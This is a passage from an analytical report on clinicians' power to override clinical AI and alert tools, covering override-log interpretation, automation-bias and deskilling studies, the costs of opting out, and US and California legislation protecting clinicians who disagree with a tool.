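It should also ask why the nurse did it. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an academic medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant on later review. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

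### A workable design

The hypothetical hospital could set up its sepsis alert like this.

| Feature | How it works |
|---|---|
| One-step override | A nurse or physician dismisses the alert with one button. It returns if the patient's risk rises further |
| Optional reason | The screen offers four reasons (already treated, another cause likely, data wrong or old, will reassess soon) and a text box. Staff can skip them |
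| No automatic treatment | A clinician has to order antibiotics or fluids. Nothing starts because nobody cancelled it |
| Fallback workflow | When the alert is off, nurses go through a short sepsis checklist each time they take vital signs |
| Power to suspend | The head of clinical informatics by day, and the senior physician on call at night, can switch the alert off alone |
| Log | The system stores the score, model version, response, time and any reason, and later adds the diagnosis |

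Giving a reason is optional because a nurse in a hurry who must give one will pick whatever is at the top of the list, and the responses reviewers study will then reflect the order of the list instead of nurses' actual reasons.

Advisory Board (2024), a health care research firm, reports a survey in which 40% of nurses at sites with automated predictions of outcomes, complications or discharge needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their judgment. The survey came from National Nurses United, a union that campaigns against this use of AI, so the figure may be too high. Letting staff edit a score is a poor remedy because it destroys the record of what the model predicted. The nurse's assessment should appear next to the score so colleagues can see both.

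When an order takes effect unless someone cancels it, a patient can be treated unnecessarily because a physician missed an alert. If physicians overlooked one alert in ten, automatic antibiotic orders would go through for 120 of the 1,200 patients a year with false alerts. But without automatic orders, the same inattention would delay treatment for 30 of the 300 patients whose alerts are correct, and delay in sepsis can kill. The hospital can avoid much of both harms by having the system take a harmless step instead and page a second clinician if nobody responds within 30 minutes.

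Suspending a sepsis alert should be quicker than restarting it. One person can switch the alert off when it starts appearing in the wrong patients' charts, but the sepsis committee should see evidence of a repair before it goes live again. The alert correctly flags 300 septic patients a year, so staff must find about six of them by other means during each week it is off. The fallback checklist therefore has to be ready before the alert is suspended.

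### Reading an override log

A high override rate can reflect postponed decisions rather than disagreement with the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* analyses the log of a blood-pressure alert for patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (60%). In 650 of those cases, they put the decision off by choosing "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient", which does not show that they thought the alert was wrong.

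Clinicians also typed 98 comments. Some wrote that another physician should handle the matter, and others that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. Sending the alert to a different person would address the first problem, and suppressing it for those patients would address the second. No one could have told the two problems apart using the 60% figure alone.

Differences in override rates between departments are just as easy to misread. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of the warnings, while family and internal medicine clinicians overrode 52%. Across all departments, clinicians overrode 60% of warnings for patients with an earlier prescription for such a drug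 on record and about 4% of the rest, so the gap between departments does not show that emergency staff were more careful. A family doctor renewing a painkiller that a patient has taken for years has information that the alert does not use.

Some log entries point to faults that no clinician could repair. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for hospital admissions that also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. Another alert prompted nurses to order a suicide assessment because of an old entry of depression on the problem list, whatever the reason for the current admission. Both alerts, like the kidney and painkiller alerts, use written rules. A learned tool has no written rule to check for the fault, so its log also needs to include the model version and the input data.

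The override log should not be used to score individual staff. A physician who overrides 13 of 20 sepsis alerts in a year has an override rate of 65%, with a margin of error of 21 percentage points, so a ranking of physicians would mostly reflect luck and differences between their patients. Staff who know that managers watch the rate can also lower it by clicking "accept" and then doing as they think best. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, similarly warns against using override rates alone to measure performance. A rate near zero could mean blind acceptance, an accurate model or a screen that gives no opportunity to disagree.

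Markey's Right to Override Act would keep clinicians who override a tool anonymous. Complete anonymity is awkward in a hospital, where the next shift needs to know who decided not to treat and why. Hospitals can name the clinician in the chart but remove the name from the data they send to reviewers.

### What has to be true for clinicians to catch errors

Many policies assume that a tool is safe as long as a clinician makes the final decision. That conclusion follows only if four things are true:

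1. Clinicians see the output in time to do something about it.
2. They can tell when it is wrong.
3. They feel free to reject it.
4. They reject the wrong outputs and keep the right ones.

Override is less reliable than any single step it depends on. Suppose, hypothetically, that clinicians see 90% of wrong outputs in time, recognise half of those, feel free to act on 90% of the ones they recognise, and respond correctly in 90% of those cases. They would stop only about 36% of the errors. Research gives some idea of the real percentages.

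### Seeing the output in time

Clinicians look at alerts when a hospital introduces them well, and they evaluated 89% of the alerts from the Johns Hopkins sepsis tool. Errors that produce no output are a harder problem, as with the 200 septic patients a year whom the hypothetical hospital's alert misses.

A missing prompt can also make clinicians less watchful. Sánchez describes a 2026 experiment by Taib and colleagues, who tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers in England's National Health Service as they examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, so the size of the drop will not carry over to a normal clinic. The direction is still worrying, because more power to override would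 not have helped clinicians with any of these cancers.

### Recognising a wrong output

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model. The Hospitalist reports that they recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Participants judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of the 457 clinicians, 226 saw explanations along with the AI's predictions.

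A standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not reverse this drop even though, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of them clearly showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

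Explanations may still affect whether clinicians respond to alerts at all. In the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, a senior adviser says the developers of one sepsis tool credited its adoption to telling users which factors triggered each alert. This supports explaining alerts that are usually right, but it is not evidence that explanations help clinicians spot the wrong ones.

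Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. Sánchez reports another experiment from 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. No hospital would keep a tool that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40, so the study shows that experts can be misled, but not how often they are misled in practice.

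Newer trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose recommendations had no planted errors.

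The average understates the effect, because half of the first group's cases contained no planted error. If those physicians did as well as the others on the clean cases, they scored only about 62% on the cases with planted errors. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with, so the course may have helped, but it clearly didn't make them safe.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, changed what physicians saw on screen. In it, 72 trained physicians worked on six cases with a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three recommendations. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence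 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result for warning lights is one of the more promising in the field, because a hospital can install them everywhere at once. The lights would be least useful where all the models make the same mistake, since a green light on a wrong answer could make a physician more confident in it. A hospital should test for this problem before buying such a system.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the most realistic numbers, from a crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without a tool that was rarely wrong. The tool displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of the 5,264 diagnoses made with its help, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those 120 (78%).

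Most of these errors don't appear to reflect automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 cases the same pathologist had also been wrong without the tool. In the other 12, the pathologist switched from a right answer to a wrong one, while 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right. The tool therefore misled pathologists very rarely, but they also rarely corrected its errors, because the samples it got wrong were mostly hard for people too.

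*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though there were too few cases to be sure. When participants followed a wrong output under time pressure, their errors tended to be worse.

These rates differ so much partly because some outputs are easier to check than others. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on a scan, while checking a suggested diagnosis can take as much work as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as checking gets harder, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists screen design and who is held accountable as other factors that seem to matter. People also defer to human advice. Sánchez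 cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert.

### Feeling free to reject it

Scientific American describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse with 14 years' experience at a hospital in Nevada. When a sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys might not clear the extra fluid and it could flood her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, but Hart refused. A physician then stepped in and gave the patient a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

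The flag may have been right about sepsis, but the treatment that the protocol attached to it endangered the patient. An override therefore has to cover the action as well as the prediction. The pressure on Hart, the nurse, to follow the alert came from his supervisor. The hospital's official position that its tools support clinical judgment did little to help him resist that pressure.

Nurses elsewhere worry about being punished for disregarding automated advice. Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that National Nurses United had helped organise more than 20 demonstrations, partly to demand protection from such discipline. The evidence consists of individual stories and a union's survey, which cannot establish how common the problem is. Employment law is part of the answer, but a hospital can do a good deal by changing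 a protocol from "start fluids when the alert fires" to "assess the patient when the alert fires".

### Rejecting the right outputs

Clinicians often override drug alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates for drug-interaction alerts from 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%. When most alerts are false, overriding them can become a reflex. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians with this habit then miss alerts that could have prevented harm.

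The override rate alone cannot show whether this has happened. In the table below, staff at each of two hospitals override 990 of 1,500 sepsis alerts.

| | Staff judge each alert | Staff override by habit |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 990 of 1,500 (66%) | 990 of 1,500 (66%) |
| False alerts overridden | 960 of 1,200 (80%) | 792 of 1,200 (66%) |
| Correct alerts overridden | 30 of 300 (10%) | 198 of 300 (66%) |

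Checking what happened to patients after an override, as in the safety reviews, would tell the two hospitals apart.

Whether overrides do more good than harm also depends on how accurate the tool is. Suppose a clinician catches half of a tool's wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 5% of its right ones. If the tool is wrong 200 times in 1,000, the clinician corrects 100 wrong answers and rejects 40 right ones, a net gain of 60. If it is wrong only 20 times in 1,000, the same clinician corrects 10 wrong answers and rejects 49 right ones, so patients would be better off on average if nobody overrode the tool.

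Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises an August 2026 *JAMA* essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, who argue that medicine is approaching the point where physicians make AI's results worse. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Adding AI improved results where people alone did better than the AI, but adding a person made results worse where the AI alone did better. They partly blame a tendency to distrust algorithms, which is strongest among highly trained experts.

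A trial that Sánchez reviews supports this. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. Access to the model helped little: the median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, although the model scored 92% on its own. The trial did not establish why physicians gained so little, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reported that John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want to be treated by a language model. Many patients would share that reluctance, but it doesn't answer the claim about accuracy. A better answer is that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. The physician and the software have the same information in a written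 case, but on a ward the nurse can see a dialysis catheter that may not be in the data. Two of the essay's authors also have financial interests in medical AI companies.

How easy an override should be may depend on why the clinician disagrees with the tool. A clinician who has information the tool lacks should be able to reject its output immediately. One who has the same information but disagrees with a tool that is nearly always right might do better to ask a colleague to look first. A hospital could therefore keep the one-step override for every tool and, for the most accurate ones, have the override prompt a quick second opinion if there is time.

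### Whether clinicians keep the skills they need

Clinicians who override a tool, or work without it during a suspension, must be able to do the job unaided. The main evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced the software, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after its introduction, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it.

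Zhou lists several reasons for caution. The earlier group of patients included more women than the later one, and the study did not report how long endoscopists spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

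| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly between the first period and the last. The inexperienced endoscopists did better while they had the software, but the improvement did not last.

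The Norwegian study is the stronger of the two because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same endoscopists throughout. For the experienced group, its margin of error rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate. But it excluded polyps under 5 mm, where the software helps most and where a loss of vigilance might appear first. The Polish endoscopists also went on using AI for other patients during the study, while the Norwegians worked without it. Skill loss is therefore unproven but worth checking for.

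Sánchez suggests that departments regularly measure how well staff perform without AI, but concedes that nobody knows how often to do this. The hypothetical hospital could turn off its sepsis alert and use the fallback checklist for one day every few months. About one septic patient would miss an alert each time, and the hospital would learn, before a real failure, whether its nurses can still use the checklist.

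### The cost of not using a useful tool

Opting out can harm patients too. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, *The Lancet*, January 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI, in which software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

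| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial found a statistically significant difference in sensitivity but not in cancers diagnosed between screenings, though it met its main aim of showing that AI was not meaningfully worse. According to Sánchez, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI compared with 5.0 without it. A programme that screens 50,000 women a year and opts out of AI might therefore find about 70 fewer cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths, so it is not yet known how many lives would be lost by opting out.

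The trial compared two ways of organising a screening programme, and neither relied on a single radiologist working without the software. Many women in the AI group had only one reader. If that reader opts out of using the software, those women get one unaided radiologist, which is less than either group received. The fallback has to be two readers, and the programme needs enough staff to provide them. Returning to double reading after a 44% cut in readings increases the number of readings by about 79%, so a programme that has let its radiologists go can no longer safely switch the software off.

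Individual clinicians should have the most freedom to opt out of tools that nobody has shown to help. The sepsis alert's effect on deaths is unknown, and a physician who prefers to work without it should not need an elaborate justification, as long as the nurses on the ward still get the alerts. Where randomised trials have found a benefit, the unit or programme should decide on opt-outs, using its own results.

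Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford, for example, spent three months testing AI software for finding adenomas. It did not keep the software, because endoscopists found adenomas in 40.1% of colonoscopies with AI and 41.8% without. Across 44 randomised trials, the rates were 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. The local study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Zhou says the question is still under discussion. But the unit decided by comparing results, and patients' care did not depend on whether their endoscopist disliked the software.

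### Oversight in design and governance

The EU's AI Act requires a human in the loop for high-risk systems, but such a rule may achieve little if the human approves every output without question. AMIA doubts that a clinician's review is enough by itself. It also wants clinicians and patients to help design a tool and later refine it, and institutions to govern and monitor it. It treats the bedside decision as a separate loop, which covers who requests an output, who receives it, how the screen presents it and whether the clinician accepts, changes or overrides it.

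The two nurses' cases show why the earlier stages matter. If oncology nurses had helped design the Sacramento alert, they could have pointed out that it can be wrong for patients with leukaemia. In Nevada, a committee reviewing the sepsis protocol could have added an exception for patients on dialysis. Either change would have protected later patients with the same condition, including those whose nurse was less experienced or less stubborn than Hart.

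AMIA also wants more human oversight as the potential for harm rises, with the strictest regulation for systems that act on patient data without a clinician. It is especially concerned about tools that keep learning while in use. A physician may learn over a year that an alert is unreliable after surgery, and an update can make that knowledge obsolete overnight. Staff need to be told about such changes before their next shift, in language they can use at the bedside.

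AMIA relies more on reasoning than on evidence about outcomes. It cites no trial in which hospitals with all of these forms of oversight harmed fewer patients, and committees, like clinicians, can fail by approving what a vendor presents. AMIA also gives institutional bodies authority over AI without saying who may use it overnight. A committee that meets once a month cannot stop a faulty alert the same night, so it has to delegate that power in advance to someone on duty and make sure the ward has that person's number.

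## Legal protection for clinicians who disagree with a tool

A clinician can get into trouble for following a tool's bad advice or for rejecting advice that turns out to be correct. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, repeats two cases from the bill's author. In one, a nurse on a telephone advice line followed an algorithm's protocol and told a patient that the problem was minor. The patient had pneumonia and failing lungs and kidneys, and died several days later. In the other, a nurse had to draw a patient's blood because of a false sepsis alert, and the blood draw added to the patient's medical bill.

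A court can hold such a nurse liable for a patient's injury, and a licensing board can restrict her right to practise. Her employer, which usually chose the tool, can discipline her even if no patient was harmed.

### Standard of care and superseding cause

Malpractice cases depend on the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful clinician with similar training would have done in the same circumstances. Those circumstances include the tool's output, but a clinician isn't careless merely for rejecting it, and following it doesn't excuse careless treatment.

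Suppose a physician at the hypothetical hospital dismisses a sepsis alert and the patient dies of sepsis. Four in five alerts there are false, so dismissing one after examining the patient can be reasonable. But the family's lawyer will have a log showing the risk score, the time and the physician's dismissal of an alert that turned out to be correct. A physician who typed "fast pulse from atrial fibrillation, will recheck at 4" in the optional reason box can defend the decision far better than one who only dismissed the alert, so clinicians have a motive to fill it in.

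When a clinician follows a wrong output, others may share the blame. Suppose a software update makes the alert misread the units of lactate results, so it shows a very high risk for a patient who is breathless from heart failure. The physician orders a large volume of intravenous fluid without checking the lactate result or the patient's history. The fluid builds up in the patient's lungs, and the patient sues the vendor, the hospital and the physician.

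A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's mistake and the injury. The vendor could argue that the physician had the chart, should have overridden the alert, and became solely responsible by not doing so. The hospital could make the same argument to defend installing the update without testing it. If a jury sets damages at $1 million and puts 50% of the fault on the vendor, 20% on the hospital and 30% on the physician, the defence would change the result as follows.

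| | Fault shared | Defence succeeds for vendor and hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $500,000 | $0 |
| Hospital | $200,000 | $0 |
| Physician | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |

Actual payments also depend on insurance, caps on damages and the rule that employers are liable for their employees' negligence. A hospital that employs the physician would often have to pay her share, so the defence is most valuable to the vendor.

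This defence is also hard to win. Courts generally reject it when the later mistake was foreseeable, and research on automation bias makes it foreseeable that a busy physician will sometimes accept a wrong output. Still, a vendor can raise the defence to bargain for a lower settlement. California has barred a related argument. The bill described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), now law, stops defendants from claiming that AI caused the harm autonomously, though a vendor there can still blame the clinician who trusted the software.

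### The federal Right to Override Act

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act*, S. 2997, mainly addresses employers' power over clinicians. It would apply to anyone who employs or pays a health care professional, including a school with a nurse's office. It would also protect physicians who have admitting privileges at a hospital without being employed there. The bill would cover algorithms based on clinical guidelines as well as tools built with machine learning.

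An employer that uses these tools would have to:

- adopt a policy that keeps outputs from replacing independent judgment and lets clinicians override in good time, when they judge it appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law
- tell staff which tools are in the workplace and that they can override them
- train staff to use and override the tools, and explain how developers built them and where they may be biased
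- let staff report problems, such as outputs they often have to override
- set up a committee that meets at least quarterly, has at least as many non-managers as managers, and includes any union that represents the staff.

The policy would also have to forbid sharing override data about a particular clinician, or about a group whose members someone could identify. The hypothetical hospital could report overrides for all its wards together, but if one physician covers most nights, a count for the night shift would identify that physician. The bill makes exceptions for informing patients about their care and for legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or other violations of law. It also allows employers to review how a tool performs.

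The exceptions don't include peer review, in which clinicians examine a colleague's care. The bill doesn't define "sharing", so a hospital could not be sure whether its quality committee may learn who dismissed an alert before a patient died. Adding confidential peer review to the exceptions would solve this.

Employers could not punish a clinician for an override that meets the policy's conditions. Punishment includes dismissal, a worse schedule, a poor performance review and the loss of admitting privileges. A separate provision protects anyone who complains about a violation, testifies about one or discusses one with a co-worker.

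Whether an override is protected depends on the clinician's own judgment at the time, and the ban on retaliation has no exception for careless overrides. A hospital that wanted to discipline a careless physician would have to show that it was doing so because of the quality of care, not the override. The ban protects only people who override a tool, so it would not have helped the advice-line nurse, who did what the algorithm suggested.

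The federal health department's civil rights office would enforce the duties on policies, training and committees, much as it enforces health privacy law. The Department of Labor would handle retaliation, with fines of up to $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations. Clinicians could sue for up to three times their losses. A court could also award $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of retaliation over an override, and $10,000 to $100,000 for each act against a whistleblower. It could order the employer to reinstate the clinician while the case continued.

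U.S. Senate records show that Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on 9 October 2025 and that it went to the health committee. No later action was known as of early December 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### What California signed and what it vetoed

California came closer to protecting clinicians who disagree with a tool. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575, both sponsored by the California Nurses Association. He also signed SB 503, the law on biased impacts, that day. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, and that the other two would have protected health care workers.

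AB 1979 got weaker as it moved through the legislature. It started as a ban on using AI to replace a licensed professional's judgment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed this to a rule that no clinical decision may rest solely on a tool's output. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April text would also have required health facilities to ensure that a professional exercised independent judgment when approving a decision based on an output. By July, the board was describing a duty to take "reasonable steps" so that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgment.

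If a physician approves every sepsis work-up without opening the chart, the hospital would have failed in its duty under the April text. It has probably complied with the later wording, which became law, if the physician had the time, information and authority to disagree. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* lists the association as neutral on the amended bill.

AB 1979 also bars facilities from using AI alone to perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. According to CalMatters' record of the bill, the state's medical boards handle violations by physicians, and the relevant licensing board can ask a court for an injunction.

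The final text of AB 2575, as recorded by CalMatters, would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" overriding a tool's output or relying on it. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow hospital policies, except policies that required them to accept an output or barred them from overriding it.

The bill would also have stopped developers and deployers from arguing that a clinician's failure to override a tool was a superseding cause. They could still have disputed foreseeability and the division of fault. In the lactate case, the vendor could not have claimed that the physician's mistake relieved it of responsibility, but it could have tried to persuade the jury that she was 90% to blame. The ban would not have applied to malpractice suits against licensed clinicians who treat patients, so a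 physician who had chosen a tool for her own practice could still have used the defence.

| | Right to Override Act | AB 1979 | AB 2575 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | No known action since referral to committee | Signed | Vetoed |
| Preserves clinical judgment | Employer must adopt a policy | Facility must take reasonable steps | Declares it state policy |
| Bars retaliation for overriding | Yes | No | Yes, if the override is the only reason |
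| Bars retaliation for following an output | No | No | Yes, if following it is the only reason |
| Bars the superseding-cause defence | No | No | Yes |

### How AB 2575 lost its notice and inventory duties

Assembly member Liz Ortega introduced the bill in February after health care workers raised concerns about AI, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*. As summarised by the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, the March text required a facility to give staff a description of a tool, and "ample time" to read it, whenever they used the tool or saw its output. At the hypothetical hospital, the sepsis alert alone would have produced at least 1,500 notices a year, and nurses would soon have stopped reading them. Patients affected by a tool would have received a plain-language version of the description in their records.

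The 9 April version was more practical. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), staff would have received the description when hired and 90 days before a tool's launch or any material change. They would also have received a yearly inventory of all tools in use. The committee then removed the notice to patients and details such as who had funded the tool.

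A later version dropped the automatic descriptions. From July 2027, staff could have asked for the inventory and for information about any tool, and employers would have had to remind them of this right once a year. A facility could have passed on the vendor's description if the vendor confirmed in writing that it was accurate. Legislators deleted these duties too. A coalition of hospitals, physicians and insurers was still objecting to the disclosure rules on 18 August, in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), so legislators probably deleted them in the last two weeks of the session.

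The on-request version would have cost little and helped clinicians. It covered intended use, uses to avoid, validation and performance, much like the federal source attributes that end on 28 December. SB 503 will require developers to give hospitals similar information about risky tools, but it does not require hospitals to show that information to the nurse who receives an alert. A hospital can still do so by linking to its one-page statement of intended use from the alert screen.

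The deletion also removed much of what the union had wanted. In May, the California Nurses Association's fact sheet *A.B. 2575* (2026) had listed rules for telling workers about AI tools ahead of protections for overriding them.

### The governor's objection

Nonalgorithmic reports that Newsom objected in his veto message to the role of the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws. The bill would have required that office to decide questions about clinical standards that are outside its expertise. The message did not mention the liability clause, so the governor's opinion of it is unknown.

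The bill's drafters tried to avoid this problem by stating in the final text that the Commissioner need not decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and that a ruling on retaliation would not settle any malpractice or licensing case. But the Commissioner would still have had to determine why the employer acted, and could have considered evidence that the worker's care was poor.

An investigator can sometimes check whether a hospital's stated reason for punishing a clinician is genuine without any medical knowledge. If a hospital suspends a nurse who dismissed an alert and says the reason is that she repeated the vital signs late, the investigator can check whether it also suspends nurses who are late but have not dismissed an alert. If the hospital says instead that her assessment of the patient was incompetent, the investigator needs some idea of what a competent nurse would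 have done.

The governor's objection is therefore sound for some of the cases the bill would likely have produced. The legislature could address it by having the nursing board or an independent clinician advise the Commissioner. The objection does not extend to the liability clause, which judges would have applied in ordinary injury cases.

Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, AB 858, on 23 September 2022 (LegiScan, *CA AB858*). The bill covered only workers at general acute care hospitals and would have required them to get the approval of the patient's physician to override the software.

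### The case made by nurses, hospitals and physicians

In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the president of the California Nurses Association called nurses "the last line of defense" for patients and said employers know it. This is the union's best argument, because hospitals defend their tools by pointing out that a clinician makes the final decision, and that defence is weak if clinicians expect punishment for disagreeing. In the earlier calculation, clinicians who felt free to disagree rejected 90% of the errors they recognised, which stopped about 36% of all errors. If fear of discipline cut the 90% to 50%, they would stop only about 20%.

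Nobody knows how often hospitals punish clinicians for overriding a tool. That uncertainty weakens the case for an elaborate enforcement system but not for the basic ban on punishment, which would place little burden on hospitals that already comply.

The union also argued that the bill would stop companies from scapegoating health care workers. It would have done so only partly, because a vendor could still have asked the jury to put most of the fault on the nurse. The liability clause still had a good rationale, which is that a vendor should not escape all responsibility because a nurse missed a problem, when the vendor can correct a faulty update for every hospital at once and the nurse can only catch its effects one patient at a time.

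The opposing coalition, which included the California Medical Association, said the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override a tool without review or supervision. That overstates what the final text allowed, since workers still had to meet the standard of care. The objection applied more to earlier wording. In April, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, recorded a concern that the bill might shield employees from professional accountability and make only the employer accountable. Legislators then limited the ban to retaliation based "solely" on an override and stated that professional duties still applied.

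The word "solely" favored hospitals over workers, because a manager who wants to punish a nurse for overriding an alert can usually cite something else, such as a late chart entry or a sharp remark to a colleague. A better test might be whether the hospital would have taken the same action if the nurse had made the same mistake without overriding a tool. Hospitals could then still discipline poor care, and nurses would have a realistic chance of proving retaliation.

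The coalition's most serious concern was peer review. The coalition argued that a hospital could face liability for reviewing or disciplining a clinician over an error, leaving it no way to deal with harm caused by a bad override. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* similarly describes the vetoed bill as prohibiting adverse action "even when a patient is harmed". Harm alone would not have removed a worker's protection, but a hospital could still have acted on evidence of substandard care. Each time it did, it would have risked a complaint and an investigation, and that risk might have discouraged some justified reviews.

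Hospitals could reduce that risk by reviewing harm the same way whether the clinician overrode the tool or followed it. If a hospital examines every death after a dismissed alert but none after a wrong alert that a physician followed, staff will learn that agreeing with the tool is safer for them. The hospital would also learn more about the tool by reviewing both.

The coalition also had a point that AB 2575 might have weakened rules that protect patients. The bill gave no weight to policies that make workers "refrain from overriding" an output, so the Sacramento hospital that required a physician's approval before a nurse could override its sepsis protocol might have been unable to enforce that rule. The bill should have specified whether requiring a nurse to call a physician first counted as a ban on overriding.

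Opponents also told legislators that AI tools are already thoroughly assessed before use and continually monitored during use. National figures on monitoring don't support this, since many hospitals did none after launch. Some of the coalition's other complaints, about the cost of disclosures and their poor fit with older software, no longer applied once legislators removed the disclosure duties.

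AB 2575 would have protected employed physicians, but physicians who own practices would have been subject to it as employers. The California Medical Association opposed the bill but supported SB 503, which gives physicians information from vendors without limiting how they manage their staff.

### Whether AB 1979 and older laws protect a dissenting clinician

A hospital that suspends nurses for overriding alerts is arguably failing to take reasonable steps to preserve their judgment, so AB 1979 may protect them indirectly. A licensing board could seek an injunction to make the hospital change its policy. But the injunction would come after the nurse had lost her job, and would not by itself restore her position or wages. A nurse deciding whether to defy a protocol is therefore unlikely to count on this protection.

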